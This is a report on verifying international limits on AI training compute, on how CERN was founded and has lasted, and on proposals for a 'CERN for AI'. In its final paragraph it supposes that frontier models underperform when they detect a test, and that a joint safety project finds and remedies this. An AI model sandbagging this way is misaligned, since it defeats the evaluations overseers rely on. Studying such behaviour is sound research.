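| Declarations of data centres and training runs | Little alone, but they give inspectors claims to test | Leave something out | Some national and EU rules |
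| Chip registry | Chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Smuggle chips, or use old ones that nobody registered | A proposal, though researchers have partial estimates |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, tampering and hidden rooms | Move the work elsewhere or refuse entry | Routine at nuclear sites, but no foreign inspections of AI laboratories |
| Records kept on chips | Which model a chip helped to train | Break the chip's security or disguise the work | Some components exist, but no complete system |
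| Power meters and network taps | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Stay within the margin of error | Research and early designs |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Build underground or use many small sites | Analysts already use them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that enough people know about | Use a small, loyal team | Common in other fields |

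Verification would start with declarations, because inspectors need something to compare with what they find. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations. International declarations would also list large data centres, their chips and their main uses.

A registry would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. This is feasible because few companies make the essential parts and machines. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But millions of chips are already in use. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading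 AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the total.

During an inspection, officials could count chips, examine seals and cameras, and compare the building with its plans. Governments have some of this access at home. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that independent evaluators work inside laboratories while models are in training. Neither arrangement would give a rival government the right to enter.

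Whistleblowing may be the quickest verification method to set up. Many people can work on a single model; OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. Inspectors could meet employees regularly and in private, so that an employer couldn't easily tell who had reported a breach. But Baker and colleagues warn that a government could limit a secret project to a few closely watched people, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

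### How a chip could keep a record

Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early, detailed design for checking training. It works in four steps:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of part of the model in its memory.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their snapshots.
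4. The company matches each snapshot to a transcript, and the two sides repeat enough of the training to check that it produces the same result.

Inspectors would work with coded fingerprints of the files, so they would not have to take the model itself. Shavit presented this as an outline with unsolved problems, and many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues found that Nvidia, Google and Huawei had introduced or announced confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute had piloted it with Anthropic. But a system that works between partners may not withstand a hostile government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that had been certified to a high standard. Replacing four million insecure chips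 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and American or Chinese inspectors would still have to trust chips designed in the other country.

Separate devices avoid part of this problem because both governments can take samples apart before installation. A power meter could show that a data centre used more electricity than its declared work required, and a network tap could record the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce such devices in months, whereas new features on chips would take years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because precise checks might need a device for every chip, and researchers do not yet know how to interpret all the readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's traffic.

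Even a small measurement error leaves room to cheat. If the readings are accurate to within 5%, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of up to 5,000.

Harack and colleagues propose analysing the sensitive material in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. The company would first give the inspectors a code that commits it to a particular file without revealing the contents. It would then load the file into the data centre, where a program would confirm that the file matched the code and check whether it complied with the rule. The inspectors would receive only the result. This is the most promising answer to the problem of secrecy, but both governments would have to trust the building, the machines and the program.

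### Three hundred random checks

If the records on chips worked, inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a share f of the declared chips took part in a forbidden training run, and inspectors check n chips at random. The chance that one check misses is 1 − f, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, in breach of the rule. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one of those chips is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the country's stock, so 300 would work almost as well for a million chips if 1% of them were misused.

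Using fewer chips doesn't necessarily help a violator avoid detection. If only 100 chips are in breach, a round of 300 checks has a 26% chance of finding at least one. But the training would take about ten times as long, and ten rounds of inspection in that time would bring the chance back to 95%.

The quality of the records matters more. If 1% of chips are used for a forbidden run (f = 1%) and inspectors recognise the run on only half of those chips, they have about a 78% chance of detecting it in 300 checks.

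### The chips that nobody declared

Now suppose the same country has 110,000 chips, declares 100,000 and does all its forbidden training on the other 10,000. Among the declared chips f is zero, so inspectors could examine all 100,000 and find nothing wrong. If they could sample from all 110,000, 50 checks would give them a 99% chance of finding at least one chip used for forbidden training.

Ten thousand chips are enough to matter. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second each, they would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

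A data centre of that size uses about 10 megawatts and is close to the limit of what analysts can reliably find from space. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of their size, but the equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

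Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can draw 10 megawatts day and night too. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that around a million chips have no known owner.

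A registry that covered every new chip would gradually reduce the problem. Inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement, and those chips would become less competitive each year.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

Supporters of AI verification often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's accounts with the material on site, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Shavit credits this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 use nuclear power. The comparison is good in one respect, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb.

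The IAEA's inspection powers took decades to develop. Governments founded the agency in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made its inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, but inspectors still worked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and look for traces of undeclared work.

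The IAEA has had successes, as in 1992, when its samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. But an Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA learned of a suspected Syrian reactor only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often heard of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these agencies too.

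An AI agreement would in some ways be harder to verify than a nuclear one. Nuclear work can leave particles that inspectors find years later, while a deleted training run may leave no trace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from compulsory inspections. They include the United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers. The IAEA can report serious breaches to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. An AI agreement between them would therefore be closer to the Soviet-American arms treaties, under which each side inspected the other and could withdraw if it found cheating.

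### Efficiency gains weaken a compute limit

Governments want to control a model's dangerous abilities, and a compute limit is a proxy for those. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The table assumes, for illustration, that the compute needed halves every year and that a dangerous model now takes 10,000 chips about a month to train.

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same model in the same time | How the site would look |
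|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | A building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 3 | 1,250 | Much like a hospital or supermarket |
| 7 | About 80 | A shipping container |

Better chips would shorten this timetable, and so would methods that spread training across many small sites. After seven years, a developer could build the dangerous model with less than 1% of the computation allowed by a limit of 10²⁵ calculations.

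If governments lowered the limit, they would have far more data centres to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 leading chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips. Two other proposals would set the ban at 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times higher.

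Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones, which is a more modest but more realistic aim than a permanent ban. Restrictions on chip production could allow more time for this, but would place a heavy burden on people who use chips for harmless purposes.

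### Which agreements need strong verification?

A government needs strong verification when it would suffer by keeping a promise that its rival secretly broke. This applies to a limit on training but not to a promise to warn of incidents, because a government that receives no warning is no worse off than before. Washington and Beijing can therefore begin exchanging incident warnings without inspectors. Senior officials were already in direct contact before the incident channel was operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

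Harack and colleagues assessed several kinds of agreement in July 2025:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
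| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row is the most optimistic, and it depends on governments making the effort. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of verification devices and $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related work, which is very little for equipment that must withstand a hostile intelligence agency. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) still described the available methods as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing. Their group includes Chinese and Western researchers, which may help, since neither government is likely to trust a device that only the other side has examined.

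Rules on released models are easier to check. If countries agreed that public models must refuse to help with biological weapons, each could buy access to the others' models and test whether they refuse. A company might recognise the testers and give them a safer version, and outsiders could not test a model that the company used only internally. But the testing would not require inspectors, new chips or access to the company's secrets.

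## How was CERN created, and why has it lasted?

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty in 1953 because they wanted particle accelerators that none of them would pay for alone. CERN has lasted mainly because each new machine was too expensive for one country, while the results had too little commercial or military value for governments to fight over. CERN is a weaker precedent for cooperation between rivals. Its scientists worked with Soviet colleagues for decades, but the Soviet Union never joined, and the members ended cooperation with Russia in 2024.

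### From a message in Lausanne to a building site

In 1947 a new accelerator in California began to produce discoveries, and European physicists had no comparable machine. According to Lew Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), it was clear by about 1950 that no single European country would pay for one. Kowarski was a physicist who helped to found the laboratory, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

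The first public proposal came in December 1949 at a conference on European culture in Lausanne. Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate, sent a message calling for a joint laboratory with more money than any national one. Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read the message aloud and added a mention of nuclear physics, which de Broglie had left out. Governments would spend freely on anything atomic, but they also wanted to keep it secret. The physicists therefore chose high-energy physics, which studies the particles that fly out of violent collisions. It shared the prestige of atomic energy but was far enough from bombs and reactors to be done openly.

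In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi took up the idea in Florence, at the general conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. With the State Department's approval, he proposed a resolution authorising UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories in fields where one country's effort was not enough. The resolution came with very little money. Italy, France and Belgium soon together pledged about $10,000 for the first studies.

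Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, then took the unusual step of choosing scientists from eight countries to advise him personally, rather than asking governments to appoint representatives. They met in May 1951 and suggested two machines, one to rival any in the world and a smaller, conventional one that could start work sooner. They also suggested a provisional organisation that would spend at most $250,000 on planning over 12 to 18 months. Every member would receive the plans, so a government could join cheaply and decide later whether to commit large sums.

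Eleven governments signed an agreement for this provisional council in February 1952. Within three months, enough of them had ratified it for it to take effect, because it cost them little. In October the council chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris, though the theorists stayed in Copenhagen for the first few years. The estimate for the first seven years was 120 million Swiss francs, which the planners raised to 130 million the following spring.

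Twelve states signed the permanent Convention on 1 July 1953. To take effect, it needed at least seven ratifications, including Switzerland's, from states that would together pay at least 75% of the contributions. This took 15 months, but the scientists went ahead without waiting for it. More than 70% of voters in Geneva backed the laboratory in a referendum, excavation began in May 1954, and the laboratory had 120 staff by September. If the large countries had refused to ratify, most of this work would have been wasted.

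The Convention entered into force on 29 September 1954, the day France and West Germany ratified it, according to CVCE (2012), a research centre on European integration. For the next eight days, until the new Council met, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi was solely responsible for everything CERN owned.

### What the governments wanted

France wanted to let Germany recover without having to fear it. A month before Rabi spoke in Florence, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed putting French and German coal and steel under joint control. A joint physics laboratory applied the same idea to science, as the historian John Krige explains in Physics Today (2004).

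West Germany had more to gain than any other member. The occupying powers had banned its scientists from applied nuclear physics and from building reactors, and in 1948 the American authorities refused physicists in Göttingen even a small accelerator. At CERN, Germans could work as equals on one of the best machines in the world, but only on research with no military purpose. Italian physicists had close ties to American colleagues, and their government was the first to pledge money. All the members hoped to stop their best scientists leaving for America.

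Britain was the least enthusiastic. It already had several accelerators and was planning more, according to STFC's *The past, present and future of UK* (2024), a history by the research council that funds British particle physics. Britain gave money to the provisional council but remained an observer. In October 1952 a member of parliament told the prime minister, Winston Churchill, that this seemed strange after his speeches on European unity. Churchill replied that "there are a lot of strange things in the world" (Hansard, 1952). Within months his government was ready in principle to join if the Convention's terms were acceptable, and a British official took a leading part in negotiating the Convention and the division of costs.

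The United States never became a member, but Krige identifies several advantages it expected from CERN:

- American engineers had developed radar, the atomic bomb and penicillin from discoveries made abroad, and stronger European science promised more of them.
- President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work. Europeans could continue the open research in the meantime.
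- A joint laboratory would tie West Germany to its neighbours and strengthen Western Europe against communism.
- American visitors could learn informally what scientists in other countries, including the Soviet Union, were able to do.

Washington could have all this without paying a share of the budget, since it had its own accelerators and CERN would publish its results. Rabi also had personal reasons. He had trained in Europe and was appalled by what the war had done to its laboratories. But he insisted that the new laboratory have no reactor, because he expected governments to put their national interests, and their private nuclear dealings with Washington, ahead of any joint project involving atomic power.

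### What the Convention requires

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. The member governments accepted a much weaker duty. They agreed to help scientists and information move between countries, but each may withhold anything whose release it considers contrary to its security.

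Each state has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting, and admitting a new member needs a unanimous vote. Contributions depend on each state's average net national income over three years. In 2026 the 25 members will pay a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN. Germany's share is 20.4%, or 252 million francs, and Estonia's is 0.17%, or 2.1 million.

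The 13 smallest contributors together pay less than 13% of the total, yet they could outvote the 12 largest on any question that needs only a simple majority. The large countries have some protection in the Finance Committee, which examines the budget before the Council does. When the Committee voted on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the majority had to include states that pay at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so under that rule they could block a recommendation if one more country, such as Norway, joined them.

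Other rules protect the laboratory from its members. The staff may not take instructions from any government. A state could not leave during the first seven years, and it must still give long notice. For example, a state that announced its withdrawal in March 2027 would pay until the end of 2028. States can stay out of some programmes as long as they join at least one that belongs to the basic programme, so a government that dislikes a new project does not have to leave CERN.

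The Convention also discourages governments from waiting for others to pay for construction, by requiring late joiners to make a special contribution towards past spending. When Slovenia became a full member in June 2025, it paid 4.1 million francs, 1.25 times its annual contribution (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*).

Anyone can read CERN's results for free, so its members need other reasons to pay. They get a say in decisions, their scientists get jobs and training, and their companies can compete for contracts. Another 11 countries, including India and Brazil, pay much less as associate members. CERN has more than 2,500 staff, but most of the people who use its machines are employed elsewhere. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* put the whole research community at about 17,000 people.

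### Rivals as guests

CERN began as a laboratory of Western and neutral Europe. UNESCO invited all its European members to the founding conference in 1951, but the countries of Eastern Europe did not reply. Yugoslavia, a communist state outside the Soviet bloc, was a founding member, but left a decade later because of the cost.

The Soviet Union had its own large accelerator at Dubna, near Moscow, and the two laboratories competed on good terms. CERN's main accelerator started up in 1959 and broke Dubna's energy record. Its British project leader, John Adams, then showed his colleagues an empty vodka bottle that had come with instructions to drink it when this happened.

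CERN and the Soviet Union signed a formal cooperation agreement in 1967, and Russia signed its own in 1993, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Contacts continued after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. After the Cold War, Russia became a substantial partner, though never a member. Its contributions included parts for one of the detectors that found the Higgs boson. Workers made these parts by melting down more than a million brass shell casings from Soviet navy stores.

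Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most of this. The steps were gradual:

1. In March 2022 the Council suspended Russia's status as an observer.
2. In June it decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. Russian scientists who already had passes could continue working at the laboratory until 30 November 2024, but CERN would issue no new passes to people from Russian or Belarusian institutions, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024).
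3. In spring 2023 the research teams agreed to leave the names of Russian institutes off their papers.
4. In December 2023 the Council confirmed its decision. Cooperation ended on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November for Russia.

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war in Ukraine, and that number later fell below 500. Around 90 were able to stay because they found posts at institutes elsewhere. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept their access to data for another year, as Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports.

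CERN made two exceptions to the ban. It applies to institutes, so a Russian citizen employed by a German university can still work at CERN. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, which is formally an international organisation with 16 member states. Their existing joint projects can continue, but they may not begin new ones.

The second exception is controversial. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, points out that Russia provides nearly 80% of Dubna's budget and 93% of its employees. She also says that Dubna collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for their links to the military. Hannes Jung, a retired German physicist, values the agreement as a remaining channel of communication. The agreement keeps open the possibility of cooperation after the war, but it weakens the claim that CERN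 has broken with Russian institutions that support the war.

The break with Russia cost CERN little. CERN has to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments, which is less than 0.2% of what members pay, and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment over a longer period. The break was also legally simple, because the Council only had to give notice that it would not renew a five-year agreement. If Russia had been a full member, with a vote and a tenth of the budget to pay, expelling it would have been slower and much more expensive.

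Changes in membership may also explain why CERN stayed in contact with Moscow after 1968 but not after 2022. Poland and the Czech Republic, which belonged to the Soviet bloc in 1968, had votes in 2023, and Ukraine was an associate member. Moscow called the decision "politically motivated". It was political in the sense that the Council consists of government representatives, who gave the war as their reason.

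### What happens when rivals are inside?

Two other projects did bring rivals together as full partners. ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France that should show whether nuclear fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The idea gained support at the 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. The International Space Station began as an American plan, which Russia joined after the Cold War.

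| | CERN | ITER | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 25 states, nearly all European | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States | The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European states |
| How they contribute | Mostly money, to a common budget | Mostly components, which each partner has built at home | Each partner builds and operates its own parts |
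| Russia after 2022 | Lost its agreement | Still a member | Still a partner |
| Timekeeping | Finished its first large accelerator on schedule in 1959 | First operation has moved from 2016 to 2034 | Crews on board without a break since 2000 |

The seven members of ITER signed their agreement in 2006, when they expected construction to cost about €5 billion. By 2024 estimates exceeded €20 billion, and the managers asked for roughly another €5 billion. One reason is that members pay partly by supplying parts. Each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided the most valuable parts among themselves. Factories in different countries then made sections of the reactor, and in 2022 engineers found that some sections did not fit properly and that cooling pipes had cracked. Fusion is also extremely difficult, so the project might have run late even if all its members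 had been friendly.

ITER has nevertheless kept the United States, China and Russia in one organisation. Russia delivered a large magnet in early 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and other members accepted it because the machine could not work without it.

The partners in the Space Station depend on one another in a similar way. The Russian section provides much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while the American section supplies most of the electricity. Neither country could easily leave without endangering its own crew and investment, so cooperation continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the full-scale invasion in 2022. The station cost more than $100 billion, and the United States paid most of it. China is not a partner. American law has restricted NASA's contacts with China since 2011, and China has built its own station.

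CERN, by contrast, kept its largest rival at a distance, so their cooperation was easy to end. Mutual dependence makes a partnership harder to end, but it also lets each partner delay or damage the joint work.

### Causes and companions of success

Some of CERN's features probably caused its success and others developed alongside it, but supporters of joint laboratories in other fields, including AI, often present them as a recipe for success.

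| Condition | Evidence | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment too costly for one state | Britain hesitated while it had competitive accelerators, and closed a major one in 1978 after its physicists had largely moved to CERN | A cause of both the founding and the survival |
| Little commercial or military value | The founders left out reactors so that governments would not compete over the results | A cause, and the reason CERN could publish everything |
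| American approval | European physicists took Rabi's speech as a sign that Washington would not obstruct them | A cause of the founding, less important later |
| A shared research agenda | Scientists had agreed on two particular machines before the governments first met | A cause of the fast start |
| A fixed site | Planning groups worked in several countries until 1954, but the 1959 accelerator still feeds the newest one | Not needed to begin, but a reason to stay |
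| Trust among scientists | Many founders knew one another beforehand, and others came to do so during the planning | Helpful at the start, and partly a result of the work |

The evidence on cost is the most convincing, because Britain's attitude changed as its own machines fell behind. But high cost alone doesn't make a joint project efficient. ITER is also too expensive for most countries to build alone, and it has one site and one goal, yet it has suffered long delays. A plausible difference is that a working fusion reactor would be worth a great deal of money, so ITER's members care who builds which part, while CERN's members have less reason to argue over who owns its discoveries.

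Kowarski credited clear and ambitious aims, scientists' involvement in the planning from the beginning, and a modest first stage that did not have to wait for the treaty. His explanation fits well with how quickly CERN was founded. It is less useful for explaining why CERN has lasted, since he wrote it only seven years after CERN began.

Trust among scientists helped Auger's advisers agree quickly, and it led many physicists to find new posts for Russian colleagues after 2022. But its importance is easy to overrate. It did not prevent the agreement with Russia from ending, because governments made that decision. Wider European integration is hard to separate from CERN's success, because it made governments more willing to join, and the laboratory then became an example of what integration could achieve.

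CERN's survival was not guaranteed either. Spain left in 1969 for financial reasons and returned in 1983. In the 1980s a shortage of research money brought Britain close to leaving too, as Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* reported at the time. Britain stayed. If it had left, it would by then have had no comparable laboratory to return to.

The members now face a similar choice on a larger scale. They have chosen a bigger collider as CERN's preferred next project, and the Council wants to be able to decide by 2028 whether to build it, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). The first phase would cost about €16 billion, roughly as much as all the members' contributions for 12 years. Private donors have pledged €860 million, or about 5% of that, as heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*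 reports. Governments agreed to share an accelerator in the 1950s because of the cost, but this one may be too expensive even for 25 of them together. The Council also hasn't settled how to govern the project, which it plans to discuss at a retreat in Estonia in February 2027.

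## What have people proposed under the name "CERN for AI"?

People have applied the name "CERN for AI" to very different institutions, from a safety institute that studies other developers' models to a world laboratory with a legal monopoly on the most advanced models. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 proposals and three existing projects under the label. These counts come second-hand from a discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. The European Commission has also adopted the name, but so far it has founded a research programme with a pilot budget of €107 million and offered subsidies for data centres, neither of which is much like CERN.

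### The first calls

Marcus writes in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* that he first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. In a New York Times article that year, he called for an international effort to teach machines to read, with results owned by the public rather than a few companies. By October 2023, he wanted a CERN for AI safety instead.

European researchers took up the phrase in 2018. *CERN for AI*, from CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure, with research and development up to the point where companies start to compete. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an international research body modelled on CERN. The summit he hosted at Bletchley that November produced a scientific review and promises on testing but did not set up a laboratory.

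LAION, a German association that publishes open training data, made a more specific proposal in a petition that spring. It asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. The centre would be publicly funded, and scientists would run it under the oversight of elected institutions. It would train open-source foundation models that anyone could use.

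Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presents LAION's proposal as an alternative to the moratorium on AI research that another open letter had just demanded. The petition received 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as unsuccessful. In a comment on the site, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich agreed that researchers needed such a centre but thought the petition oversold large language models.

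### Safety research or advanced models?

Later proposals differ most in what the laboratory would do. In some, it would only study how to make AI safer. The fullest early version of this idea is the AI Safety Project, which Lewis Ho and colleagues described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). In other proposals, the laboratory would build the most advanced models itself, on the theory that whoever builds them decides how safe they are.

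*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* takes that theory furthest by proposing that only one laboratory in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The laboratory, MAGIC, would look for new designs that are safe from the start and for ways to restrain existing systems, and all member countries would share the benefits.

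*We can prevent AI disaster*, a version of the proposal published in TIME for general readers, would make it illegal for anyone but MAGIC to pursue AGI. Most other AI work could continue, just as ordinary drug research continues while a few highly secure laboratories handle lethal pathogens. The article adds a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute, which it compares to international controls on uranium. MAGIC would therefore need verification methods that governments do not yet have.

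In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage also wants one project to lead the world, but he would achieve this by persuading companies and countries to join it. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues want Europe to build trustworthy models that can compete with American ones. They wrote it for a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations.

### One site or several?

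MAGIC would be a single facility. Juijn and colleagues would put the researchers in one "talent hub" and the machines at one to five computing sites. This is sensible, since it matters more to have the researchers in one place than the chips. Brundage is open to a project spread over several locations.

The main argument for putting research at one site is security. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* argues that a central site makes it easier to apply strict protection and to give people different levels of access, which will matter more if the research produces results with military uses. It would still connect the centre to researchers elsewhere in Europe. The European Commission has gone further in distributing research by founding a "virtual institute" with no central laboratory.

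### Allies only, or rivals too?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would guard the buildings, networks and staff. He compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft programme in which the United States has priority and allies get limited access. He warns that the strict security would probably slow research and make recruiting harder.

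According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, Belfield earlier proposed a broader "CERN for AI" that would centralise the training of frontier models, alongside an agency that monitored compute. Only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It compares this with a purely American project, regulated private companies and a global project under the UN.

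Other proposals would leave out both leading powers. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of "bridge powers" could build frontier models and must do so to protect its members' sovereignty. Public AI (2025) describes a similar public-private laboratory as an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments backed.

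By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the United States and China should jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world, because a race for supremacy has serious harms, as the nuclear arms race did. Theirs is the only one of these designs that starts with the two countries whose rivalry causes most of the problem, and it is also the one that current chip controls would most directly obstruct.

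### Open or secret results?

LAION's petition is the most open proposal, but it still makes an exception for dangerous work. LAION asked for safety laboratories with security levels like those in biology, whose findings would still reach the public. Supporters on the petition site argued that openness would let outsiders check whether the technology served everyone. Opponents replied that openness could give anyone the means to design a lethal weapon.

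In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) take the comparison with biology much further. They work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and present their laboratory as an alternative to an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Its governance would draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The laboratory would have to protect its models' parameters and prevent leaks. It would also need plans for a discovery that threatened global security, since keeping a result secret does not help if someone outside is about to make the same discovery.

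MAGIC would share a breakthrough only after proving it safe. Juijn and colleagues propose deciding case by case whether it is responsible to share results or necessary to keep them secret.

### Six designs compared

| Design | Purpose | Members | Control | Dangerous results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety research | Experts from governments, companies and civil society | Agreements with developers govern access to models | More access for people with higher clearance |
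| Open-source facility | Open models and research on their safety | The EU, four named countries and others that are willing | Elected institutions oversee the scientists | Study under graded security, then publication |
| MAGIC | Safe advanced AI, with a monopoly | All countries that sign | An international organisation | Release only after proof of safety |
| Pooled project | Secure, safe AI beyond human level | A small coalition of countries and companies that grows | Still open | The full model stays inside, and others get smaller versions |
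| European plan | Trustworthy general-purpose models | EU countries and like-minded partners | Strong leadership with democratic oversight | Secrecy where necessary |
| CIGI laboratory | Safety and security of highly advanced AI | Countries that choose close coordination | Rules drawn from high-containment laboratories | Containment and emergency plans |

Juijn and colleagues give the clearest budget, at €30–35 billion over three years. LAION specified 100,000 chips rather than a sum of money. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. The two laboratories below would get their compute in different ways, which affects almost everything else about them.

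### A laboratory that only studies safety

Ho and colleagues proposed the AI Safety Project as one of four possible international bodies. The other three were a commission to help experts agree on AI's opportunities and risks, a governance organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to widen access to leading models. The Safety Project could therefore concentrate on research.

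The project proposed by Ho and colleagues would bring together leading researchers and engineers on the scale of CERN or ITER. They would have ample compute for experiments, but would get the most advanced models through agreements with the companies that developed them. They would look for ways to build and deploy AI that make it more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues do not insist that the body be purely intergovernmental, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society.

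Suppose three companies let the project examine their latest models, and the researchers find that all three models perform below their ability when they detect a test. The researchers could try remedies on small models of their own, check the most promising one on the companies' models and publish it. No single company could have compared the three models, because none would show its own to the other two. But each company would decide whether to adopt the remedy, and the project could not delay a release. The project would need a regulator to turn its findings into rules.

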